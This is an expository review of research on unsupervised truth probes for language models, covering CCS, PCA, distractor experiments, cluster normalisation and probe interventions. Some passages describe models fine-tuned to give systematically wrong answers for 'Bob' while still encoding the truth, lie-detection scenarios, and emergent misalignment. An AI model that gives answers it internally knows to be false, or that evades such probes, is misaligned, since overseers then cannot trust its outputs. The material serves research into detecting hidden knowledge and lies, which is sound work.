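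Marks also subtracted the average activation separately from the plain and the negated statements, much as CCS does for the two answers. Linear probes could then no longer detect "not", but they could still detect its XOR with "Alice". When Marks shuffled the model's weights, accuracy on the XOR did not exceed 75%, which a probe can reach without a separate XOR direction. The direction therefore comes from training and is not present in every large network.

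Replies to the post report more mixed results. One commenter probed another model for the XOR of "Alice" and the sentiment of Amazon reviews and reached only 75% accuracy, although probes for each property alone exceeded 90%. Another found that the small model Pythia-70m exceeded 75% only in its last layer and at one stage of training. XOR directions are evidently common enough to explain the banana results, but not universal.

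Nobody has established why models have XOR directions. Shah suggested they are useful because a model with directions for two features and their XOR can compute any logical function of the two with a linear readout. A commenter proposed instead that they are a by-product of crowding. If a model consistently computes "Alice" slightly differently when "not" is present, a probe can pick up the difference.

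The XOR direction was much less salient than the features it combined. In Marks's data, "not" appeared on PC1 and "Alice" on PC3, but their XOR began to appear only around PC6. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes a similar imbalance in a small network trained to compute logical ANDs. A linear readout could recover XOR, but the weights listed in the paper imply that its weight vector must be about 2.4 times as long as the one for a single feature. Ordinary labelled probes penalise large weights, so they tend to learn the single feature. CCS and pair-difference PCA lose that protection because they first remove the answer word and the shared distractor, which leaves them to choose among the interactions.

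### Alice's stated and implied opinions

A more realistic distractor is another person's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues added an introduction describing Alice as an expert on film reviews whom everyone agrees with and copies. After each review, they added a sentence saying that Alice thought it was positive or negative, chosen at random. On Chinchilla, all the label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and failed to predict the review's sentiment, and the results for CCS no longer split by seed.

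The result held in every layer of Chinchilla that Farquhar and colleagues tested, and was similar on the other datasets and on T5-11B. One mention of Alice's view was enough to produce it in these two models. T5-FLAN-XXL needed about five mentions, such as an added sentence calling the review clearly positive, and even then some CCS runs did not follow Alice.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that the methods may have found something unrelated to Alice. Her stated opinion is either "positive" or "negative", and in every pair, one prompt ends with her word and the other with the opposite word. A direction for "these two words match" would therefore produce the same results as a direction for "Alice believes this". The prompt also describes everyone as copying Alice, which makes agreement with her the likely continuation, so the methods may have found which continuation the model predicted.

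The next experiment avoids the matching words. Each prompt gave Chinchilla three worked examples in which Alice chose the topic of a text, followed by a new text without Alice's opinion. In the default version, Alice answered all three correctly. In the modified version, Alice was an anti-capitalist who deliberately gave the wrong answer whenever the topic was a company. The worked examples were the same for every question, so no inserted word revealed Alice's answer. Half of the new texts were about companies. Farquhar and colleagues used only the other half to choose the sign of each probe, so that a probe tracking Alice's answers would get the company texts wrong.

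Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer on texts about companies but were accurate on the rest. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct answer on both kinds of text. But the first three principal components showed four clusters, one for each combination of topic type and correct choice. Farquhar and colleagues take this as a sign that PCA and k-means were also sensitive to the change.

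The effect did not appear in the other models. On T5-FLAN-XXL, accuracy stayed high on all topics. On T5-11B, CCS was about 60% accurate on texts that were not about companies and much more accurate on those that were, with either version of the prompt, which suggests that it had mostly learned to recognise companies. The effect is the closest the experiments come to showing that a method can recover a character's beliefs, but it was found with only one method, one model and one character. The blog post describes another attempt, using statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, but the resulting probes were inconsistent and had low accuracy, possibly because of a bug or because Chinchilla was too weak.

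### Three prompts for the same questions

The fourth experiment varied the prompt's wording without inserting a distractor. Farquhar and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, and asked whether a given answer was true or false. They compared a plain prompt with a "literal" prompt, which began with an instruction to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths, and a "professor" prompt, which presented the same instruction as one given to a Professor Smith. The instruction came from the original TruthfulQA paper, where it had made a model's answers more truthful.

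The label-free methods did poorly on Chinchilla with the plain prompt. They did better with both longer prompts, especially PCA and k-means, and the true and false answers formed somewhat clearer clusters. On T5-11B, the methods stayed mostly at chance with all three prompts. The results on T5-FLAN-XXL showed no consistent pattern apart from a gain for k-means with the professor prompt.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that if a method detected knowledge, its results would not depend on such instructions. The evidence is also consistent with a milder reading, in which the instruction makes literal truth more salient to the model. That would still be a problem in practice, because someone without labels can't tell which prompt made truth dominant.

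### Agreement between CCS and PCA

The last experiment compared the answers of CCS and pair-difference PCA question by question. If two methods with accuracies a and b made errors independently, they would agree on a fraction ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) of yes/no questions. This is 68% if both methods are 80% accurate. CCS and PCA agreed more often than this formula predicts in every case Farquhar and colleagues tested.

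They take this as further evidence that the consistency condition contributes little, and suggest that other methods with different motivations may behave similarly. The agreement is only modest evidence, because any two reasonable classifiers tend to fail on the same hard questions.

### Beliefs of simulated characters

A better loss might rule out directions that track "Banana", but Farquhar and colleagues expect a harder problem to remain because language models can simulate people. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous individuals believe helps a model predict text on the internet. A coherent character's beliefs would pass most consistency tests, so adding more tests would not single out the model's own knowledge.

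Burns had suggested that only a few features would pass, so researchers could examine each one. Farquhar and colleagues reply that a model can represent a very large number of characters. A highly capable model might even represent an agent almost identical to itself that is wrong only about the point in question. They are more than 95% confident that CCS will not be directly useful for aligning AI systems, and 70% confident that label-free consistency methods in general will not be. They would reconsider if someone showed, for example, that models encode their own knowledge differently from the knowledge of characters they simulate. One commenter on the post objected that Chinchilla has no knowledge of its own, because it was trained only to predict what people write.

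### Models trained to answer wrongly for "Bob"

A more direct test requires a model that gives a wrong answer even though it can demonstrably produce the right one. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built 96 such models from eight base models and 12 datasets. They fine-tuned each one to answer correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for instance, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

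The activations still contained the correct answers. A probe trained on correct labels in Bob's contexts reached an AUROC of 0.862 on hard questions, compared with 0.867 in Alice's contexts. To test whether a probe could find these answers without seeing correct labels in Bob's contexts, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's contexts and tested them on Bob's. In a stricter version, they trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

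They report the share of a performance gap that each probe recovers. The lower end of the gap is the AUROC, measured against the truth, of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers. The upper end is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts. On hard questions, the two AUROCs are 0.53 and 0.87.

| Method | Trained on Alice, tested on Bob | Trained on Alice's easy questions, tested on Bob's hard ones | Trained on all questions and contexts, tested on Bob's hard ones |
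|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled probe on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% | not applicable |
| CCS | 66% | 54% | 15% |
| Pair-difference PCA | 66% | 54% | 36% |

On Bob's hard questions, a recovery of 75% corresponds to an AUROC of 0.79, and 54% to about 0.71. Both kinds of probe gave useful information about the truth while the model's output was wrong, which is evidence against the idea that a model's knowledge is accessible only when it is playing a truthful character. In later layers, labelled probes sometimes switched to predicting Bob's wrong answers, but the label-free probes, CCS and PCA, rarely did. When the label-free probes failed, they usually did poorly on Alice's questions too, so a user could have noticed the failure.

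The last column is the setting label-free methods were designed for, where a user trains them on everything, including questions nobody can answer. CCS fell from 54% to 15% and PCA from 54% to 36%, even though Mallen and colleagues used the correct labels to choose the sign. The extra data included both Bob's contexts and harder questions, so the drop could come from either. A drop would be expected if the name "Bob" interacts with the answer, as "Banana" does. Training only on Alice's easy questions avoids the drop, but someone has to know that the model is truthful there, which is a form of supervision.

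Scores fell even more when Mallen and colleagues varied the wording on Mistral 7B, replacing the single prompt template with a random choice among ten or more that differed in style and syntax. In the test of transfer from Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones, CCS dropped from 67% to −1% and PCA from 59% to 6%, while the labelled probe on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%. When every template ended by asking whether the statement was factually correct, CCS recovered to 52% and PCA to 64%.

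These models are a limited test of hidden knowledge because their training included correct answers in Alice's contexts, which gave the probes a truthful context to learn from. Mallen and colleagues did not test a model whose answers are false only on questions that people can't check.

### Probes during role-play

Later studies examined whether a model's representation of truth changes when it plays a character. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B as it imitated 15 historical personas, including Darwin and Aristotle. The study applied truth probes trained on labelled data to false claims that the persona would have believed, such as the claim that light travels through an ether. Probe scores were scaled so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Fine-tuning the model on the persona's answers raised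 the scores of these claims by only 0.05, although the model identified itself as the persona 98% of the time. Prompting also had little effect.

Ordinary role-play left Llama's representation of truth mostly intact, as the results with Bob would suggest, but deeper training had a larger effect. Training a model on a written description of a character's worldview raised the scores by 0.12. Emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data such as bad medical advice makes a model behave badly in general, raised the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28.

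In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found much larger changes in Gemma 3 27B. They trained a probe on labelled basic science questions, then had the model process prewritten conversations in which it claimed to be conscious or endorsed the power of chakras. By the end, the probe scored wrong answers to questions about the conversation's topic as more factual than right ones. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the scores shifted back and forth depending on which side was being played. A science-fiction story on a similar theme had much less effect. The two studies used different models, topics and methods of inducing a role, so it is unclear why one found stability and the other reversals.

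Lampinen and colleagues also ran CCS 100 times and kept the 70 probes that were at least 90% accurate on basic science questions asked without a preceding conversation. After the conversations, many of these probes scored below chance even on the basic science questions, on which the labelled probe had stayed roughly stable.

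## Which principal component separates true from false statements

Farquhar and colleagues inserted words and opinions into prompts to create artificial sources of variance that could compete with truth. Ordinary statements also differ in many ways besides truth, such as wording, subject and the size of the numbers in them. Several studies have compared truth with these other sources of variance. In simple statements about cities and numbers, truth has appeared on the first, second or fourth principal component, depending on the model, the layer and the token at which researchers read the activation.

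### Statements from fixed templates

Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters in *The Geometry of Truth*. They built each dataset from a single template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", so that its statements differed in little except truth.

To choose which token's activation to use, Marks and Tegmark asked the 13-billion-parameter model whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" was true, and replaced one activation at a time with the matching activation from the same prompt about Toronto. Replacing activations at the city's name, the end of the statement or the end of the prompt pushed the model's answer towards "TRUE". They reasoned that the activations at the end of the statement were most likely to represent its truth, so for this model they used the activation at the full stop.

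They then ran PCA on activations from the statements alone, without using contrast pairs or asking the model whether the statements were true. In the two larger models, true and false statements formed separate groups on the first two principal components. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the first principal component from statements about cities also separated true from false statements in other datasets, including more varied ones from earlier studies.

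Marks and Tegmark designed their datasets to make truth likely to appear in the top principal components. They chose countries for the false statements in proportion to how often each appeared in the true ones, so a statement ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than any other. They limited number comparisons to numbers between 51 and 99 because the size of the numbers dominated the top components when the range started at one. When they used activations from the last word instead of the full stop, the top components sometimes grouped statements by that word, regardless of whether they were true. In the smallest model, number comparisons clustered by features such as the presence of "eighty". The plots therefore show that truth is a large source of variance once careful dataset design has removed larger ones.

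### Affirmative and negated statements

When two datasets were plotted together, their true and false statements did not always separate in the same direction. In the 13-billion-parameter model, statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" separated by truth in opposite directions, but in the largest model they separated in the same direction. Within the 13-billion-parameter model, the directions for statements about cities and their negations changed similarly across layers, from opposite in early layers to perpendicular in middle layers and the same in later ones.

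Marks and Tegmark suggest that truth competes with another feature, which might be "close association", such as that between Beijing and China. Affirmative statements that pair associated words are true and negated ones are false, so this feature correlates with truth in opposite directions in the affirmative and negated datasets.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, describe this structure as a two-dimensional subspace. Its general truth direction separates true from false statements of either polarity, where polarity means whether a statement is affirmative or negated. Its polarity-sensitive direction also separates them, but the sign reverses for negated statements. The score on the polarity-sensitive direction therefore follows the truth of the sentence without "not":

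| Statement | True? | General direction | Polarity-sensitive direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | +g | +h |
| Paris is in Spain | no | −g | −h |
| Paris is not in Spain | yes | +g | −h |
| Paris is not in France | no | −g | +h |

Here g and h are the sizes of the scores. With equal numbers of each kind of statement, the general direction contributes g² to the variance and the polarity-sensitive direction contributes h². If nothing else varies much, PC1 is the general direction when g is larger and the polarity-sensitive direction when h is larger. In the second case, PC1 sorts affirmative statements correctly and negated ones backwards, so its AUROC for truth over the whole dataset is 50%.

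Affirmative statements separate along the line (g, h) and negated ones along (g, −h). The cosine similarity between these lines is

(g² − h²) / (g² + h²)

This is −1 when g is zero, 0 when g and h are equal, and 1 when h is zero, which matches the opposite, perpendicular and aligned arrangements in the plots. The same algebra explains why labelled probes fail on negation, as Levinstein and Herrmann observed. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the direction (g, h), and its scores on negated statements are proportional to g² − h². If h is larger than g, the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones.

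*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) reports a case where h is larger. In the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, the two separating directions had a cosine similarity of −0.415, which implies that h² is about 2.4 times g². Vicidomini ran PCA, without subtracting the mean, on the differences between true and false statements of both polarities. PC1 had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with the polarity-sensitive direction and 0.157 with the general one. A direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 98.1% on other affirmative statements and 7.9% on negated ones.

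The relative strength of g and h changes with depth. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explained in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7 of 32, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 33%. By layer 16, the general direction explained more. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace is a transitional stage in the model's processing. Depth alone does not determine which direction dominates, since Vicidomini found the polarity-sensitive direction dominant about halfway through Qwen's layers.

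In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger and colleagues estimated the general direction from labelled affirmative and negated statements and used it to build a lie detector. According to a summary of the paper on the Alignment Forum, the detector was 95% accurate on 52 realistic scenarios in which a model lies, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for CCS. The conference abstract gives 82% for realistic lies. The general direction could itself be a combination of other features, a possibility conceded in a reply to a commenter below the summary.

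### The confidence term in CCS

Pair-difference PCA selects for high variance by design. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem show that CCS also selects for high variance, because of the confidence term in its loss. They trained linear probes on layer 16 of Llama-2-7B with the full CCS loss and with each of its two terms alone. The table gives average accuracy in percent over 30 random starts, on datasets where CCS works well.

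| Dataset | Both terms | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 100 | 100 | 66 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 | 96 | 64 |
| Cities | 99 | 98 | 70 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 94 | 67 |
| Film reviews | 87 | 81 | 60 |

The consistency term was the original motivation for CCS, but removing it lowered accuracy by at most six points, while removing the confidence term lowered it by 26 or more. The confidence term was meant to stop a probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Schouten and Bloem tried to prevent this in other ways, by fixing the length of the probe's weight vector and excluding directions along which the training data do not vary. Accuracy stayed between 58% and 77%, so the confidence term must do more than rule out that answer.

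Confident probabilities require scores far from zero, and a weight vector of fixed length produces such scores only along a direction in which the activations vary a lot. On film reviews, probes trained with the confidence term alone had an average cosine similarity of more than 0.5 with PC1 of the activations. Probes trained with the consistency term alone had almost no component along the top principal components. A direction with little variance can satisfy the consistency term because it keeps both scores near zero and both probabilities near 0.5.

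CCS therefore finds truth more easily when truth is salient. The confidence term helps on these datasets because truth is among the top principal components. If truth were less salient, the term would pull the probe away from it.

### The last word and the full stop

Schouten and Bloem also classified statements with each of the first five principal components of the pair differences. They did this at two tokens, the last word and the full stop after it. Accuracies in the table are percentages, and the CCS columns give the median of 30 runs. The last four datasets test commonsense or logical inference. In COPA, the task is to choose the more likely cause or effect of an event, and in the other three it is to judge whether a conclusion follows from a text.

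| Dataset | PC1, last word | Best of PC1–PC5, last word | CCS, last word | PC1, full stop | Best of PC1–PC5, full stop | CCS, full stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 100 | PC1 | 100 | 56 | PC4 (94) | 92 |
| Translations | 98 | PC1 | 99 | 99 | PC1 | 99 |
| Cities | 99 | PC1 | 99 | 51 | PC2 (97) | 98 |
| Amazon reviews | 94 | PC1 | 94 | 53 | PC2 (92) | 93 |
| Film reviews | 87 | PC1 | 87 | 87 | PC1 | 88 |
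| EntailmentBank | 82 | PC1 | 86 | 86 | PC1 | 93 |
| SNLI | 77 | PC1 and PC3 (77) | 86 | 81 | PC1 | 85 |
| COPA | 54 | PC2 (71) | 55 | 49 | PC5 (65) | 47 |
| RTE | 49 | PC2 (68) | 50 | 58 | PC2 (66) | 57 |

On statements about cities, PC1's accuracy fell from 99% at the last word to 51% at the full stop, one token later. PC2 scored 97% at the full stop, so the information was still in the activations. On number comparisons, the useful component was PC4. Without labels, no one could tell from the variances that PC2 or PC4 was the right component. On COPA and RTE, even the best of five components was weak, and its accuracy is somewhat inflated because it was chosen using labelled data.

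Vicidomini gives one reason why the choice of token matters. At the full stop, both statements in a pair have the same token, so any difference between their activations must come from something the model computed earlier and carried forward. At the last word, the activations also differ because the words themselves differ. In the embeddings, before the model had done any processing, the top direction had an average AUROC over six models of 53.4% at the last word and exactly 50% at the full stop. The average gap between the top direction and a labelled probe was 1.6 points at the last word, compared with 9.4 at the full stop.

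Word identity may therefore explain some of the high PC1 scores at the last word. It does not explain the Amazon review scores well, because every pair ends in "positive" and "negative" and normalisation removes the average difference between them. Schouten and Bloem did not identify what PC1 captured at the full stop, but they suspect it was a property that varies a lot in general and has little to do with the contrast.

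### Relative contrast as an eigenproblem

CCS succeeded at the full stop on all three datasets where PC1 failed. Its consistency term penalises directions that don't give the two members of a pair opposite scores, however large the variance along them. Schouten and Bloem argue that a probe should look for this relative contrast directly, by finding a direction along which the differences within pairs vary more than the individual activations do.

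PCA maximises the variance of the difference between s⁺ and s⁻, the scores of the two members of a pair. This variance is E[(s⁺)²] + E[(s⁻)²] − 2E[s⁺s⁻]. Schouten and Bloem propose two alternatives. Difference-relative contrast subtracts the first two terms and maximises only −2E[s⁺s⁻]. Ratio-relative contrast divides the variance by the sum of the first two terms, which gives 2 if the scores are exact opposites, 1 if they are unrelated and 0 if they are identical.

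Suppose along direction A the two scores are unrelated and each has a variance of 9. Along direction B, which represents truth, one score is +2 and the other is −2.

| Quantity | Direction A | Direction B (truth) |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of s⁺ plus variance of s⁻ | 18 | 8 |
| −2E[s⁺s⁻] (difference-relative contrast) | 0 | 8 |
| Variance of the difference (PCA) | 18 | 16 |
| Ratio-relative contrast | 1 | 2 |

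PCA returns direction A, while both versions of relative contrast return the truth direction. Relative contrast would not rule out the "Banana" and "Shed" interaction, because scores along it are also opposite within every pair.

Both alternatives are eigenproblems, which have exact solutions, so unlike CCS, their results do not depend on a random starting point. Solving an eigenproblem means computing a table of numbers from the activations and finding its eigenvectors, which are directions ranked by eigenvalue. Each eigenvalue measures how strongly its direction shows the desired property.

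Using activations at the full stop, difference-relative contrast scored 99% on cities, 93% on number comparisons and 93% on Amazon reviews, compared with 51%, 56% and 53% for PC1. The new methods were more predictable than CCS but not more accurate. They almost exactly matched CCS where it gave the same result on every run, and scored between its worst and best runs where its results varied.

### Eigenvalues as a warning

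Unlike a single probe, the list of eigenvalues gives evidence of whether a dataset isolates one feature. If it does, one direction should have opposite scores within pairs and the rest should not, so the first eigenvalue should be much larger than the others. Schouten and Bloem saw this pattern for Amazon reviews. COPA had a flatter list with two large eigenvalues, and SNLI had a more gradual decline in which no single eigenvalue stood out. CCS was unreliable on the two datasets with flatter lists. On SNLI, for example, its accuracy at the last word ranged from 49% to 90% depending on the random start.

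Each COPA question describes an event and offers two possible causes or effects. The top eigenvector classified the answers with 53% accuracy, so Schouten and Bloem examined the questions where its scores for the two options differed most. The eigenvector separated unpleasant options from pleasant ones. For "The host served dinner to his guests", the option "His guests went hungry" scored 3.2 and "His guests were gracious" scored −2.3. For a scientist who conducted an experiment, the option that she fabricated her data scored 3.9 and the option that she validated her theory scored −2.9.

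The second eigenvector predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best of 30 CCS runs at 68%. PC2 of the ordinary pair differences did about as well, at 71%, so the eigenproblem was more useful here only because it indicated that a second direction was worth examining. A person still had to read examples to recognise the first direction as sentiment.

A single large eigenvalue is weaker evidence than a flat list of eigenvalues, because it indicates that one feature dominates the contrast, and that feature could be something other than truth.

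Schouten and Bloem also used the method to find several features on purpose. They wrote four versions of each statement about a city, with the right or wrong country and with or without "not", and combined all six pairs. The first eigenvector separated true from false statements, the second tracked whether the statement would be true without "not", and the third detected "not". The first two reproduce the directions that Bürger and colleagues described, with the general truth direction first.

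### Truth's share of the variance in different tasks

Most of these datasets contain simple facts. Poulis and colleagues compared simple facts with counting and arithmetic. For each task, they trained a probe on labelled activations from layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured the share of activation variance along the probe's direction. They then found the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to the probe's direction.

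| Task | Truth direction | Largest perpendicular direction |
|---|---|---|
| One fact about a city | 17.0% | 29.3% |
| One negated fact | 13.6% | 8.5% |
| Two facts joined by "and" | 29.3% | 18.5% |
| Counting over two cities | 3.3% | 11.6% |
| Counting over five cities | 1.1% | 42.6% |
| Two counts over six cities | 1.1% | 34.8% |
| Arithmetic with one operation | 1.0% | 32.6% |
| Arithmetic with two operations | 0.7% | 36.0% |
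| Arithmetic with three operations | 0.5% | 28.2% |

For negated facts and for statements that join two facts, the truth direction has more variance than any direction perpendicular to it. PC1 must then lie within 45 degrees of the truth direction, so an unsupervised method has a good chance of success. For arithmetic with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", the truth direction accounts for 1% of the variance and another direction for almost 33%. The labelled probe still separated correct equations from incorrect ones well. Poulis and colleagues did not identify what the higher-variance direction represents, but it could plausibly be the size of the numbers, given what Marks and Tegmark found.

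The low shares for longer arithmetic and for counting over several cities mean something different, because correct and incorrect statements overlapped heavily even along the direction trained to separate them. Reordering the components would therefore not have helped much.

Truth directions from one task also transferred unevenly to others. At layer 25, a probe trained on one-operation arithmetic reached an average AUROC of 96% on the three kinds of fact. A probe trained on counting over two cities reached only 57% on counting over five, compared with 82% for a probe trained on five. The drop already appeared with three cities. With two, the model can check whether both are in the country without counting. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on affirmative facts had an AUROC near 0% on negated ones, as expected where the polarity-sensitive direction dominates.

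The prompt also affected the truth directions. When Poulis and colleagues asked "Is the following correct?" before each statement and ended the prompt with "Answer:", the directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to the ones found without the question. Transfer from one-operation arithmetic to facts rose to 100%. Replacing the question with a meaningless phrase of the same length changed the directions less and did not produce the same improvement. Transfer remained poor for the harder tasks, possibly in part because their statements are longer.

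Mixing datasets can also hurt label-free methods. Vicidomini compared the top direction of the pair differences with a labelled probe in Qwen2.5-1.5B. On 45 pairs of well-known facts, the top direction had an AUROC of 93.8% and the probe 98.9%. On 250 pairs from CounterFact, a set of often obscure facts, the figures were 79.2% and 85.4%. On 250 pairs that mixed CounterFact with TruthfulQA, the top direction fell to 63.8% while the probe stayed at 84.1%. Vicidomini attributes this large gap to the truth direction differing between types of fact, which the probe can handle by combining several directions.

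### Low-variance directions and interventions

A preference for high variance can also be useful. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show that labelled probes can go wrong by relying on directions with very little variance. They studied regression probes, which predict a number instead of a yes/no label. The probe's weight on a principal component is

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is the covariance of the component with the target, σ² is its variance, n is the number of samples and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. Ordinary least squares sets λ to zero, and ridge regression uses a positive value.

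A component unrelated to the target still has a small covariance with it by chance. If the target has a standard deviation of 1 and the component has a standard deviation of σ, this covariance is typically about σ/√n for n samples. Without a penalty, the component's weight is then about 1/(σ√n), which grows as σ shrinks. With 8,000 samples, an unrelated component with σ = 0.01 gets a typical weight of 1.1, while a relevant component with σ = 2 and a correlation of 0.5 with the target gets 0.25. With a penalty of λ = 10,000, the two weights become about 0.0001 and 0.19.

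Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with the birth years of 8,000 people. In a prompt about one person, they replaced the activation's score along the probe's direction with the score from a prompt about another person, then checked whether the model's predicted decade of birth changed to the second person's. As a reference, they also trained a direction to make this replacement work.

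| Direction | Variance along it | Error after replacement | Angle to reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.021 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Ridge regression | 3.83 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| Trained on replacements (reference) | 8.28 | 6.4 | 0° |

Without any replacement, the error was 13.7. The least-squares direction predicted birth years best on the data used to fit it, but the model did not use that direction. Accuracy on new data revealed the problem here, but not in a small transformer trained on an artificial task. In that transformer, the least-squares probe predicted better than the ridge probe even on new data, although replacements along its direction had almost no effect.

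Marks and Tegmark ran a comparable test on truth, rather than on a birth year or an artificial quantity. They added or subtracted a probe's direction and measured how far the model changed its answer about whether a translation was correct. A value of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model called false statements true as confidently as it normally does true statements, or the reverse. They fitted the probes to statements about cities and the negations of those statements.

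| Probe | False to true, 13B | True to false, 13B | False to true, 70B | True to false, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between class averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |

The three probes classified the translations about equally well, but the difference between the average true and average false activations usually had the largest effect. For a yes/no target, ridge regression approaches this direction as its penalty grows, so the result fits the argument of Emneby and colleagues. Marks and Tegmark explain it differently. They argue that logistic regression tilts its direction to reduce interference from other features, which helps classification but moves the direction away from the one the model uses.

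A direction that changes a model's answers when used for intervention may still track something other than truth. Marks and Tegmark also took the difference between the average activations of texts with likely and unlikely last words. This direction classified truth poorly on many datasets, but intervening with it in the 13-billion-parameter model changed the answers about translations, with effects of 0.70 and 0.54, possibly because true translations are usually also the likely ones.

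These findings justify distrusting directions with almost no variance, but not searching for the direction with the most. In the birth-year experiment, the top principal component had a variance of 25,570, about 6,700 times that of the best ridge direction, which put little weight on that component. Ridge regression could give it little weight because the labels showed which components varied with birth year. PCA ranks directions by variance alone, so it would have returned the top component.

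## Clustering activations to remove distractors

In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) try to remove high-variance confounds before searching for a truth direction. They sort contrast pairs into clusters of similar prompts and normalise each cluster separately. If the clusters split by a distractor, such as whether the prompt ends in "Banana" or "Shed", the distractor is constant within each cluster, and subtracting the cluster's average removes the distractor's effect. The method doesn't require labels or knowledge of what the distractor is.

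### The procedure

The method, called cluster normalisation, has five steps:

1. Record the activation at the last token of both members of each contrast pair.
2. Average the two activations in each pair.
3. Run a clustering algorithm on these averages.
4. Within each cluster, subtract the average "positive" activation from every "positive" activation and divide by the standard deviation. Do the same for the "negative" activations.
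5. Train CCS or run pair-difference PCA on the normalised activations from all the clusters together.

The second step is meant to preserve information about truth. Each pair has one correct and one incorrect member, so averaging their activations cancels the effects of correctness and the answer word and keeps what the two prompts share. The clusters should then reflect shared properties, such as an added word.

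Laurito and colleagues use HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds dense groups of points separated by sparser regions. Unlike k-means, it does not need the number of clusters in advance. The user sets only the minimum cluster size, which was five pairs in these experiments.

Laurito and colleagues apply cluster normalisation only to the training data. They normalise the test data in the ordinary way, with one average for each answer word, because a new question may not belong to any of the training clusters. The probe must therefore find a direction that still works when the distractor is present.

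### An example with two added words

In the earlier "Banana" and "Shed" example, the directions for the answer word, the added word and their interaction each have scores of +1 and −1, and the direction for correctness has scores of +0.5 and −0.5. Suppose half of the reviews with each added word are positive.

The pair averages are zero on every direction except the one for the added word, where they are +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed", so they form two clusters. In the "Banana" cluster, every "positive" activation scores +1 on the interaction direction, so subtracting their average leaves 0. Correctness is +0.5 for half of these activations and −0.5 for the rest, so its average is 0 and subtracting it changes nothing. The table shows the difference between the two members of each pair after both kinds of normalisation, without dividing by the standard deviation.

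| Added word | Review | Interaction, ordinary | Correctness, ordinary | Interaction, by cluster | Correctness, by cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | positive | +2 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Banana | negative | +2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Shed | positive | −2 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Shed | negative | −2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

With ordinary normalisation, PC1 is again the interaction direction, which has a variance of 4, compared with 1 for the correctness direction. With cluster normalisation, the interaction contributes no variance, so PC1 is the correctness direction.

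Another kind of interaction remains after the subtraction. Suppose the model also has a direction for the product of correctness and the added word. Values along this direction change sign with correctness inside each cluster, so they average zero there and the subtraction does not affect them. If activations varied more along this direction than along the correctness direction, PC1 would classify "Banana" prompts correctly and "Shed" prompts backwards, much as the polarity-sensitive direction does with affirmative and negated statements. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that such terms remain, and count them as features related to knowledge.

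### When normalisation removes truth

Ordinary normalisation needs the correct answer to vary across the dataset, and cluster normalisation needs it to vary within every cluster. If 90% of the "Banana" reviews were positive and 90% of the "Shed" reviews were negative, the variance due to correctness would fall from 1 to 0.36 in both clusters, even though the dataset as a whole was balanced. If all the "Banana" reviews were positive and all the "Shed" reviews were negative, this variance would be zero.

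Subtracting the averages of small clusters can remove the truth signal by chance. When the two answers are equally common, five randomly chosen pairs all have the same correct answer one time in 16. On average, subtracting the averages of a five-pair cluster removes a fifth of the variance due to correctness.

A more serious problem is that the pair averages may encode the correct answer. Both members of a pair contain the same review, so anything the model represents about the review's sentiment remains in their average. Suppose the example has another direction on which both members score +2 if the review is positive and −2 if it is negative. The pair averages then differ more by sentiment than by the added word, so splitting them into two clusters would separate positive reviews from negative ones. In the cluster of positive reviews, "positive" is always correct, so subtracting the average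 removes correctness but leaves the interaction with the added word.

| Property that the clusters follow | Variance due to the interaction | Variance due to correctness |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary normalisation) | 4 | 1 |
| Added word | 0 | 1 |
| Review's sentiment | 4 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |
| Something unrelated to either | 4 | 1 |

The same could happen with statements of fact. Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements form separate groups in some models even when the prompt does not ask about truth. Laurito and colleagues assume that pair averages carry no information about knowledge. They list this assumption as a limitation, saying that it seems to hold in practice but may need more investigation.

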